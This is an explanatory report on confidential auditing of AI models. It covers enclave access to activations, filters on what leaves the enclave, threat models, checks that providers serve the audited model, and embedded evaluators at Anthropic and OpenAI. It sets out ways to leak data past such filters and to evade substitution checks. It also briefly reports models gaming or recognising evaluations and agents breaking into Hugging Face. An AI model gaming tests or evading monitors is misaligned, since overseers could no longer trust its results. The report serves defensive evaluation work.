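According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, an earlier Pour Demain brief on the EU's code of practice called for de facto white-box access alongside ordinary testing and access to documentation. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that a secure version would need to hide each side's data from the other, produce results that reveal little beyond what the parties agreed, and let each side verify what ran. They also discussed legal safeguards and limits on bandwidth. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Pour Demain has since run a model with about 744 billion weights in an enclave.

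### Four ways to examine a model

Pour Demain calls the interface the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists its four functions: activation capture, representation steering, expert-routing analysis and input gradients. McCann-Sayles and Verma work at Tinfoil, which hosted Pour Demain's test. The company sells enclave services, so it benefits if evaluators adopt the design.

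Capture means reading activations, and steering means changing them, as described earlier. Expert-routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which many small networks called experts replace the single feed-forward part of a layer. A router selects a few experts for each token. GLM-5.1, the open model that Pour Demain tested, uses 8 of 256 experts, according to Vultr's *GLM 5.1*. As a result, only about 40 billion of its weights are active for each token, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.1*.

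An evaluator could record the router's choices and look for experts that the model uses mainly for questions about topics such as dangerous pathogens. If the provider claimed to have removed that knowledge, the evaluator would have reason to examine those experts more closely, though they might handle only biological vocabulary.

Input gradients measure how much a chosen number, such as a probe's score or the probability of a refusal, would change if the vectors for the prompt changed slightly. They help an evaluator see which words most affect that number and search for prompts that get past safety training.

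Pour Demain intends the interface to provide such signals without revealing the model's weights, but gradients make that difficult. Suppose a model had a single layer that turned two input numbers, a and b, into the score 3a − 2b. Its gradient would be (3, −2), which are its weights. In a deep model, the gradient mixes the weights of many layers and changes with the prompt, so an evaluator couldn't read the weights directly from it. Still, each gradient contains thousands of numbers that depend on the weights. A provider might reasonably allow capture but refuse gradients, or let the evaluator's code use gradients inside the enclave but release only the prompts it finds.

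The abstract gives three examples of what evaluators could look for: abilities a model suppresses, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that the provider failed to remove. Fine-tuning is the more direct test for suppressed abilities, but it isn't one of the four functions, so an evaluator who needs it would have to negotiate for it separately.

A fixed interface should make the evaluator's code easier to review, because the provider could examine the four functions once and then focus on how each new test uses them.

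The interface would still need to hide the model's design, a task that Trask and colleagues list among the next steps for confidential evaluation. An evaluator who can request "layer 40" learns that the model has at least 40 layers. The interface could accept "halfway through the model" instead.

### How much may leave, and in what form

The filter, which Pour Demain calls a governed egress pipeline, restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. The amounts vary enormously with what an evaluator asks for. As an illustration, take a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, each stored in two bytes. Capturing every layer produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or 1.31 MB, for each token. For a test set of a million tokens, the totals would be:

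| What leaves the enclave | Size for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Vectors from all 80 layers | 1.31 TB |
| Vectors from one layer | 16.4 GB |
| One two-byte probe score per token | 2 MB |
| One yes-or-no verdict per token | 125 kB |
| One yes-or-no verdict per 1,000-token prompt | 125 bytes |

Returning probe scores instead of all the vectors cuts the output by a factor of about 650,000. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B, which has the dimensions used in this example, take up about 140 GB, so a thief who hid them in the scores would need about 70,000 evaluations to extract them all.

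A cap on volume does little to protect small secrets, and the bandwidth limit that Bau proposed for NDIF has the same weakness. The number 8,192 fits in two bytes, and a 2 MB allowance could hold hundreds of pages of hidden instructions to the model.

The evaluator's program could also send data that doesn't match its label. A million two-byte "scores" could hold 122 complete vectors from one layer. That is far too little to copy the layer, but could be enough to reconstruct a prompt of up to 122 tokens with the recovery methods described earlier.

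So the filter also has to check the form of the results. Google documents such a filter for operational data leaving another enclave system. The programs inside can't add new measurements while they run, and the filter removes everything from each report except measurements declared beforehand, with labels drawn from a small fixed set. For an evaluation, the declaration might allow one score per conversation, given as a whole number from 0 to 15, because a program could easily hide data in the later decimal places of a score.

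A score from 0 to 15 can still carry four bits of other information. To prevent that, someone has to check that the program computes the agreed probe, or the filter has to release only averages. If each of 1,000 conversations gets a score between 0 and 1, changing one conversation moves the average by at most 0.001. An evaluator could still run the test twice, with and without that conversation, and compare the averages. Rounding makes this harder, and adding random noise makes it harder still but reduces accuracy.

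### One evaluation, from agreement to result

Suppose a provider says it has removed a model's knowledge of certain dangerous experiments. An evaluator has several thousand true and false statements about these experiments and wants to know whether the model's activations still differ between the true ones and the false ones.

The parties first agree on the terms of the test. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to confidential computing, lists what such an agreement should cover: signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging, attestation evidence and the conditions for releasing keys. For this test, they would also specify which layer the probe may read, how many probes the evaluator may train, and which results may leave the enclave. Those results might be the probe's accuracy on each of ten topics, rounded to the nearest whole percent.

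The enclave then starts. Once attestation succeeds, the provider releases the model's key and the evaluator sends its encrypted statements. Inside the enclave, the model processes each statement while the interface captures the vectors from the chosen layer. The evaluator's code trains a probe on half of the statements and tests it on the other half.

The filter compares the output with the declared form. Ten whole numbers between 0 and 100 pass, and the filter records the release. The evaluator gets the numbers with a signed statement identifying the model, code and data that produced them. The enclave deletes the vectors when it shuts down.

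If the probe is right 88% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, the model probably still represents some of the knowledge, though the probe may instead be detecting differences in wording between the true and false statements. The evaluator would want to compare the probe with a classifier given only the words, and would have to request that comparison separately if the original agreement didn't include it.

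This limitation is serious because, in the auditing experiments, tools that read activations often produced leads that an auditor then had to follow up, and approving each new question would slow that work. A strict filter suits an evaluator who wants to check a particular claim better than one who is searching for unknown flaws. Pour Demain may have had this in mind, since it proposes starting with a pilot facility of limited scope and refers to "safety-critical claim classes".

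### Who has to trust whom

The abstract mentions a formal threat model without describing it, but the design has to guard against at least the evaluator, the provider and whoever hosts the machines.

A dishonest evaluator might try to take the weights, the model's design or other people's prompts. The enclave keeps the weights away from the evaluator, and the interface and filter limit access to the rest. Even with a good filter, a program could still leak secrets, for instance by taking longer to finish or by crashing on purpose. The enclave could counter these signals by releasing results at a fixed time and reporting every failure in the same way.

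A dishonest provider might try to read the tests or submit a safer model than the one its customers use. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors will know they are testing the correct weights, but attestation alone can't show that customers use the same weights. The provider's own software, which outsiders couldn't fully inspect in the Gemini pilot, could also detect a test and alter the activations before the probe reads them.

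A dishonest host might attack the hardware, and splitting a large model across several GPUs gives it an additional target, the links between them. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, another Tinfoil publication, explain that NVIDIA's Hopper chips leave these links unencrypted even in confidential mode. Pour Demain's test used eight Hopper GPUs. Parts of a split model's activations cross the links, so someone with physical access to the server might be able to read them there.

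NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links. But on the Blackwell servers tested in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), the host ran the software that manages the connections between GPUs, and customers couldn't verify that software or its routing tables through attestation. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which also sells enclave services, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the gap.

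Pour Demain describes three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently, so that as many providers as possible will take part. The abstract doesn't identify them. The main choice is who runs the machines, and there are three obvious candidates:

| Who runs the machines | What the provider has to trust | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The interface and filter, since the weights stay on its premises | That the provider won't attack hardware in its own building |
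| A neutral host | The host's physical security, as well as the interface and filter | The host's physical security |
| The evaluator or a regulator | That the evaluator or regulator won't attack hardware holding the weights | Mainly the provider's software, since the tests stay on its own premises |

In every case, both sides also have to trust the chip maker.

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing models on private benchmarks, compares using a trusted third party with using an enclave on a shared platform. Without an enclave, both sides must trust the third party to keep the model and the questions secret. An enclave replaces much of that trust with a technical check, so combining the two is safer than using either alone.

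A provider would probably accept machines on its own premises first, as Google did in the Gemini pilot. A neutral host would be fairer to both sides, but the provider would have to send the model weights, its most valuable file, to someone else's building.

### The test on GLM-5.1

For the test, Pour Demain used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source plug-in from the UK's AI Security Institute for reading and steering activations in vLLM. The plug-in's hooks, small pieces of Python attached to the model, run when a layer finishes. vLLM processes many requests together, so the plug-in tracks which tokens belong to which request and captures or steers activations only for the tokens in the user's request. It moves the captured vectors from GPU memory to CPU memory, compresses them without loss, and returns them to the user when the answer is complete.

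In Pour Demain's design, the filter has to take over that last step, because the plug-in was built for researchers who are allowed to have the vectors. The released plug-in also captures and steers only the residual stream, and doesn't cover expert routing or input gradients. Adding input gradients would take considerably more work, because vLLM is built to generate text and doesn't normally compute gradients.

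GLM-5.1 ran on one server with eight H200 GPUs. At two bytes per weight, the model would need about 1.5 TB of memory, but the GPUs have about 1.1 TB in total, so Pour Demain presumably used the published version with one byte per weight.

The size matters because some behaviour appears only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found that the closely related GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognised them, but did not find this behaviour in smaller models. However, anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the test gave no one a reason to attack the enclave or the filter.

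McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain's technical brief also demonstrates the access-control and governance layer. They don't describe any attempt to get forbidden data past that layer, which is the test a provider would care about most.

### What the enclave and the hooks cost

McCann-Sayles and Verma give timings for a smaller model, which they don't name, and percentages for GLM-5.1:

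| Set-up | Without confidential computing | With it | Added time | Added time on GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Slower mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Slower mode, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Confidential computing added 7% to 11% overhead in normal serving and 33% to 38% with the hooks attached. The overhead is larger with the hooks because the processor has to send the GPU every instruction individually, which is known as eager mode. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, so vLLM normally saves time by recording the whole sequence once, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single instruction. The replay happens entirely on the GPU and never runs the hooks' Python code, so the plug-in switches the recording off.

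Eager mode is slow on any machine, and an enclave makes it slower. Verma and Drean explain that calculations inside a GPU run at nearly full speed, but everything passing between the processor and the GPU must be encrypted and go through a shared staging area. On Hopper chips, sending an instruction took about twice as long in confidential mode, or 2.6 times as long if the processor waited for the result. This delay occurs hundreds of times per token in eager mode, compared with a few times when the model uses recorded sequences.

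The 33% to 38% increase is only what the enclave adds to a set-up that is already slow. On the smaller model, going from normal serving to hooks in an enclave raised the time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds. Of the extra 1.72 seconds, eager mode without encryption accounts for 1.14, encryption for another 0.53, and the hooks for 0.05. A researcher who already uses the plug-in would see the time rise by about a third, while a provider comparing the evaluation with its normal service would see it take nearly five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't give the equivalent total for GLM-5.1.

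The fivefold figure probably isn't typical either. When the institute generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-weight model on one GPU, outside an enclave, the plug-in was only about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM. Large batches give the GPU more work per instruction, which hides much of the delay. Similarly, Verma and Drean found that confidential computing alone slowed text generation on Blackwell by about 1% to over 100%, depending on the software and on how many requests ran at once. Yin and Wang also reject a single overhead percentage.

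Evaluations that only need the model to read a prompt can avoid most of the problem, because the recording helps mainly with writing. The model reads a prompt in one large calculation but writes an answer one token at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes another system for capturing activations from very large models, which didn't use CUDA graphs because it only needed the model to read. The test of removed knowledge described above also needs no written answers. But an evaluator who wants to see what a model represents while it reasons or acts still needs the model to write, which is the slow part.

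Moving the vectors out of the GPU also takes time. On one H200, Yin and Wang measured transfer speed dropping from 55.14 to 10.35 GB per second under confidential computing. At those speeds, the 1.31 TB from the illustration would take about two minutes instead of 24 seconds, which an evaluator could easily accept. Many small copies are a bigger problem, because even a 32-byte copy took about 35 microseconds in confidential mode. If the software copied each of 80 layers separately, these delays would total 2.8 milliseconds per generated token, compared with about 0.13 milliseconds to move the data at 10.35 GB per second.

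McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers with hooks in eager mode and replaying the rest. A simple probe might not need eager mode at all, because its calculation is a short GPU operation that could in principle be added to the recorded sequence. Only the score would then leave the GPU, so this arrangement would reveal the least about the model and also be among the fastest.

The existing tools are fast enough for many evaluations. The institute ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with GLM-5 outside an enclave in 5 minutes and 43 seconds, using five machines with four GPUs each. Increasing that time by a third would bring it to just under eight minutes.

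### What still has to be built

Pour Demain considers confidential computing itself "production-ready". The GLM-5.1 test supports this on speed and size but provides little evidence of security against a determined host. The interface is less advanced, and Pour Demain calls it a concrete design that still needs implementation and empirical validation. No provider is publicly known to have let outsiders read a closed frontier model's activations this way.

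A closed model may also be harder to fit into an enclave than GLM-5.1. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of the largest models to need enclaves that span many machines, and they list this as future work. Some providers use chips other than NVIDIA's. Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing as of an October 2025 workshop, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A provider whose chips lack this support would have to move its model to other chips for the evaluation and show that the activations stay close enough to the originals for the probes to work.

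*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a general gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those put into practice. A useful next trial of Pour Demain's design would put a secret, such as a hidden instruction or a private set of fine-tuned weights, into an open model and pay outsiders to get it past the filter. This would not require permission from a closed provider and would give providers evidence on the risk that worries them most.

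## Using activations to prove which model answered

Customers learn little from an audit of one model if the provider serves them another. Evaluators have the same problem when the activations they read in an enclave come from a model that no customer uses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether customers can detect such substitutions through commercial interfaces.

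A provider's main motive for substituting another model is to cut costs. It can save memory and computation by serving Llama 3.1 70B to customers who pay for the version with 405 billion weights. It can also quantise the advertised model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Some substitutions may be well-meant, for example when a provider reroutes requests because the advertised model is busy.

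### What questioning can detect

Different models write in recognisable styles, and earlier classifiers could tell them apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models from the originals, the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of MMLU questions correctly at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

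A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on large models, but not when the provider mixed in answers from a quantised model. When these made up 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls small shares like this the hard and economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while most answers stay genuine.

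Without special hardware, the strongest evidence came from log probabilities, which an auditor can compare with those from a local copy of the model. The auditor needs the weights to do this, and some providers don't return log probabilities. The values also vary somewhat between machines. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. They considered enclaves the most robust solution, if providers adopt them and publish the hashes customers need. In their test, an enclave reduced the throughput of Llama 3 8B by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

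Questioning has since become cheaper and better. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour and compare its choices with those of a trusted copy. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. The test detected most complete substitutions among 16 models. However, a changed system prompt could also trigger a false alarm, and a reseller that recognises the questions can evade the test.

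This works for checking resellers because the developer's own interface serves as the trusted copy. But someone who suspects Anthropic's or OpenAI's own interface has no independent copy to compare it with.

### TOPLOC

A provider could instead send evidence from the model's activations with each answer. Ong and colleagues introduced a method for this, TOPLOC, in 2025 for open models that run on other people's computers. Sending whole vectors would take too much space, since the final vectors of Llama 3.1 8B occupy 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 values furthest from zero and encodes them with their positions.

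Suppose the final vector had six numbers and the method kept two:

(1, −9, 2, 7, 0, 3)

The largest values, ignoring signs, are −9 at position 2 and 7 at position 4. The straight line through (2, −9) and (4, 7) is y = 8x − 25, so the provider sends 8 and −25. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and finds its largest values at the same positions. The formula gives −9 and 7 there, which the verifier compares with its own values, perhaps −8.9 and 7.1. Another model would probably have its largest values at other positions, such as 1 and 6, where the formula gives −17 and 23. Those numbers are unlikely to match the actual values there.

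With 128 values, the line becomes a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The coefficients take two bytes each and other information adds two bytes in total, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the full vectors.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generation, because the verifier only has to read the finished text. The project used TOPLOC to check text that strangers' computers had generated for training a model. It paid for valid work, penalised invalid work, and needed to check only a random sample, because contributors couldn't predict which texts it would choose.

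### Why the verifier has to tolerate differences

The verifier can't require identical numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order can depend on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

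TOPLOC therefore accepts differences up to a fixed threshold. Its developers reported no false alarms and no missed substitutions in tests that included changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that a single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. When they trained a separate classifier for each model on TOPLOC's fingerprints, the classifiers detected 4-bit quantisation from a few tokens. So the fingerprints contain the information needed to detect such deviations, but a verifier has to calibrate the test to the model and to the machines it considers acceptable.

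Activation-DiFR makes a fingerprint by multiplying the activation vector by a random matrix that both sides know, which shortens the vector to a few numbers. The verifier does the same and measures the distance between the two results. In a difficult test where the two sides used different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

Both kinds of fingerprint show only that the right model has read a text, which a cheaper model may have written. A dishonest provider could generate an answer with the cheaper model and then run it through the advertised one to get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would require the computation the provider wanted to avoid, but they also say that reading is often three to five times as fast as writing, so the trick could still save money.

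One remedy is to check the choice of tokens too, using a method called Token-DiFR. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the verifier can predict over 98% of an honest provider's tokens, and a cheaper model's choices stand out. Token-DiFR needs no activations, and it detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

### SVIP

Users who can't run a large model themselves can't use TOPLOC. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for these users that relies on a platform connecting them with computing providers. The platform trains several small networks on the specified model's final-layer activations. It also gives each user a 48-bit secret and gives the provider only an encoded version of it.

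For each prompt, the provider feeds the hidden states and the encoded secret into one of the small networks and returns the output z, a vector of about 4 kilobytes. The user's computer turns z into a prediction f(z). From the prompt x and the secret s, it separately computes the correct label y(x, s). The provider passes if the two are close enough:

‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ < η

The platform sets η so that an honest provider passes about 95% of the time. In tests with five open models of 13 to 70 billion weights, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts and failed to detect a smaller substitute model on at most 2.4%. Combining 30 prompts would reduce both error rates below one in 100,000, at least if the provider substitutes a model on every prompt. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

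Sun and colleagues tested three attacks:

- Without the secret, a provider can compute the correct label itself and search for a z that produces it. This succeeded 99.9% of the time, which is why they added the secret.
- A provider can train an adapter that makes a cheap model's hidden states resemble the expensive model's. For Llama 2 13B, this stayed below a 50% success rate with up to 400 prompts under the same secret.
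- A provider can pose as many users, collect secrets with their encoded versions, and learn to decode them. It recovered none with 10,000 pairs and at most 40% with 200,000, but between 60% and 92% with a million.

The platform therefore has to change each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the networks after 200,000 secrets, or roughly 80 to 120 million prompts. Each retraining takes under an hour and a half on one GPU.

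SVIP has a gap similar to TOPLOC's, and probably larger. Its formula uses the prompt's hidden states, so a pass shows that the specified model processed the prompt. A cheaper model could still write the whole answer.

### Who needs the weights

A TOPLOC verifier needs the model's weights and the full conversation, including any hidden instructions, and a customer of a closed model has neither. SVIP's users don't need the weights, but the platform needs the model's hidden states to train the networks used in the check, and Sun and colleagues intended SVIP for models with public weights. A closed provider could train those networks itself, but it would then know how to decode the secrets the check relies on.

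An evaluator with attested access could help with both methods, although none of these papers tests this. For TOPLOC, the provider would attach a fingerprint to every answer from its public service. The evaluator would send ordinary-looking prompts as a customer, then submit some of the answers with their fingerprints to the enclave that holds the audited model. The enclave would recompute the activations and return only "match" or "no match". This comparison would also test whether the activations in the enclave resemble those of the model in use.

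The provider could then keep its commercial service outside enclaves, which would be much less disruptive. But it would have to supply its hidden instructions to the enclave, and it could still cheat by writing with one model and reading with another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can let a verifier check which model answered without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to specific weights without listing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

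Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be easier than repeating it. For example, to test a claim that two large matrices A and B multiply to C, the checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the two results will probably differ. Proofs of inference extend such random checks to every step of a model, and use the commitment so that the checker never needs the weights.

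The time needed to prove a model's run has dropped quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving the run still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It isn't zero-knowledge, though, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

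Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, FlashProve processes 1,024 tokens in about nine seconds when batched. By default, each proof checks only one generated token, the most likely next token. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but less strictly.

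Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes the exact output of ordinary inference hard to determine. The whole-number version in Sable assigns the highest probability to a different next token than the original does at about 14% of positions, and the one in FlashProve does so at 7% to 9%. A provider would have to serve this version to customers, or the proof would describe a model the customers don't use.

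*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this. The provider runs its normal service, records the computation, and later proves that randomly chosen parts were correct within rounding error. The default settings can catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but a provider that skips just under half of the work can still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet shown that this version of the prover hides everything it should.

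A zero-knowledge proof could in principle also cover a probe, since a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications. The provider could then prove the probe's score without using an enclave or releasing any activations, but none of these systems does this yet.

### Attestation compared

An attested service adds much less overhead than a proof. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open system that serves Llama 3 8B from an enclave on an Intel processor and an H100. The enclave increased the median delay before the first token by 6.7% and reduced throughput by 3.8%.

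OpenPcc also prevents a provider from attesting one machine and answering from another. Each enclave creates its own key pair and includes a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The customer encrypts the question with that public key, so only the attested machine can read it.

| Method | What it shows | Who can check | Reported cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The named model read this text | Anyone with the weights and the conversation | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a pass through the model for each check | The conversation, to the verifier |
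| SVIP | The named model probably read this prompt | The user, once a platform has trained the check | 4 KB and under 0.01 s per prompt | A compressed vector made from hidden states |
| Sable | A whole-number version of the model produced this answer | Anyone with the conversation | 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | The weights, after about 20,000 proofs |
| FlashProve | A whole-number version prefers this next token | Anyone with the text | About 9 s of GPU time per 1,024 tokens, 401 billion weights | The weights stay hidden |
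| Attested service | Genuine hardware loaded the named software and weights | Anyone with the expected hashes | 6.7% more delay and 3.8% less throughput in OpenPcc | Nothing by design, though attacks on enclaves have succeeded |

For a closed provider, attestation is the only one of these methods that both adds little overhead and works on the model as customers normally use it. Proofs are better suited to occasional checks, or to cases where the parties don't trust the chip maker or the people with physical access to the machines.

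### Tying the audit to the service

The simplest link between an audited model and a deployed one is a hash of the weights. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model card, the developer's description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. A hash can provide that guarantee if someone checks it both at the audit and at deployment. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the enclave that serves customers starts only if its model's hash matches the one in a public audit record. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), Tinfoil, which hosted Pour Demain's test, already has a tool called Modelwrap that links a commitment to the weights with an enclave's measurement.

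Publishing a hash of the weights would let outsiders see each time the weights changed, without revealing the weights themselves. A provider that now updates its models without announcing it might object to this more than to the cost of the enclaves.

Quantisation changes a model's stored weights, so their hash no longer matches the original's, even if the provider keeps the same product name. A probe calibrated on the original may also give different verdicts on borderline prompts. The safest approach is to audit the quantised file that customers will use. Even then, the serving software may quantise other values as it runs, such as the stored results of earlier tokens. A hash of the weights won't show this, so the published record also has to include the number formats and the software.

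Any further training also produces a new hash, however small the change. If each new hash cancelled the audit, a provider might put off useful safety fixes. It would be more practical to mark the new version as unaudited, rerun the agreed probes on it automatically, and reserve a full audit for larger changes or unexpected scores. The hash can't be used to decide when a full audit is needed, because it doesn't show how much the model has changed.

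Routing is harder to handle because one product name may cover several models, with software choosing between them for each request. Each of these models needs its own audit and hash, and each answer needs a signed statement of which model produced it. Otherwise, a provider could publish the hash of an audited model and run that model in a genuine enclave, but send most customers' requests to a different model.

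A model with the right weights can still behave differently under another system prompt, so Song's commitment covers the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens as well as the weights and number formats. The prompts can stay secret under this commitment, but an evaluator would still need to test the model with them in place.

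## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a provider can ask an engineer which model customers are using and see how the company routes their requests. This requires no enclaves or cryptographic proofs, but anyone who reads the evaluator's report has to trust the evaluator. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided to admit outside evaluators under contract. Neither is publicly known to have offered them an attested interface to a model's activations.

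### From pilots to pledges

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank GovAI, calls such arrangements embedded assessments and describes two pilots. Its co-authors include Tlaie and Casper, who had earlier argued for deeper technical access. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

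The safety lab Apollo Research took the break-in as evidence that outsiders were examining models too late. The break-in began well before any release, according to the lab's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

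In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to pace their development. He wanted each leading company to grant "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

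Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker promise than Altman's, since a company could claim to keep it by letting an outside team test a model over the internet. When OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators in November, it cited the Accord and left out Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but not Altman's promise.

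### What the evaluators asked for

The evaluators published their own terms on 18 September, in an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Transluce's *Governance* page, from the nonprofit lab that chairs the network, now puts the number above 200. The letter has five conditions:

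- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
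- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should survive an unwelcome finding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools and private conversations with staff.

The letter doesn't mention activations, but its last condition would let evaluators read them at any company whose own risk assessors do. If a company's risk assessors work only from transcripts, the condition wouldn't give evaluators access to activations.

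In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues go further and call for continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They say a company that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. Serious concerns that the company doesn't resolve should go to its board, and eventually to a government body.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Probes would fit this approach well, because the developer and evaluator could agree in advance which probe scores would count against a claim.

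OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. They include time for the company to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often allow such a delay, as Carlini and colleagues did with their extraction attack. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about poor management, which nobody could exploit.

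### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reports for a Japanese news site in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

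*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto the risk assessments METR will publish. But Anthropic can require narrow redactions. It says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, citing computing power and training as examples. A model's architecture, including its number of layers and vector length, would presumably count too. METR might then be able to publish a probe's result but not the layer it came from.

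Whether METR may read activations depends on whether Anthropic's risk assessors can, since METR is supposed to have nearly the same access. The assessors plausibly can, because Anthropic used interpretability tools in its audit of Mythos 5.2, but a general promise of similar access is weaker than a clause that names activations. METR's published work at Anthropic under this kind of access concerned the speed of research and hasn't yet required activations.

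Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

### Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI

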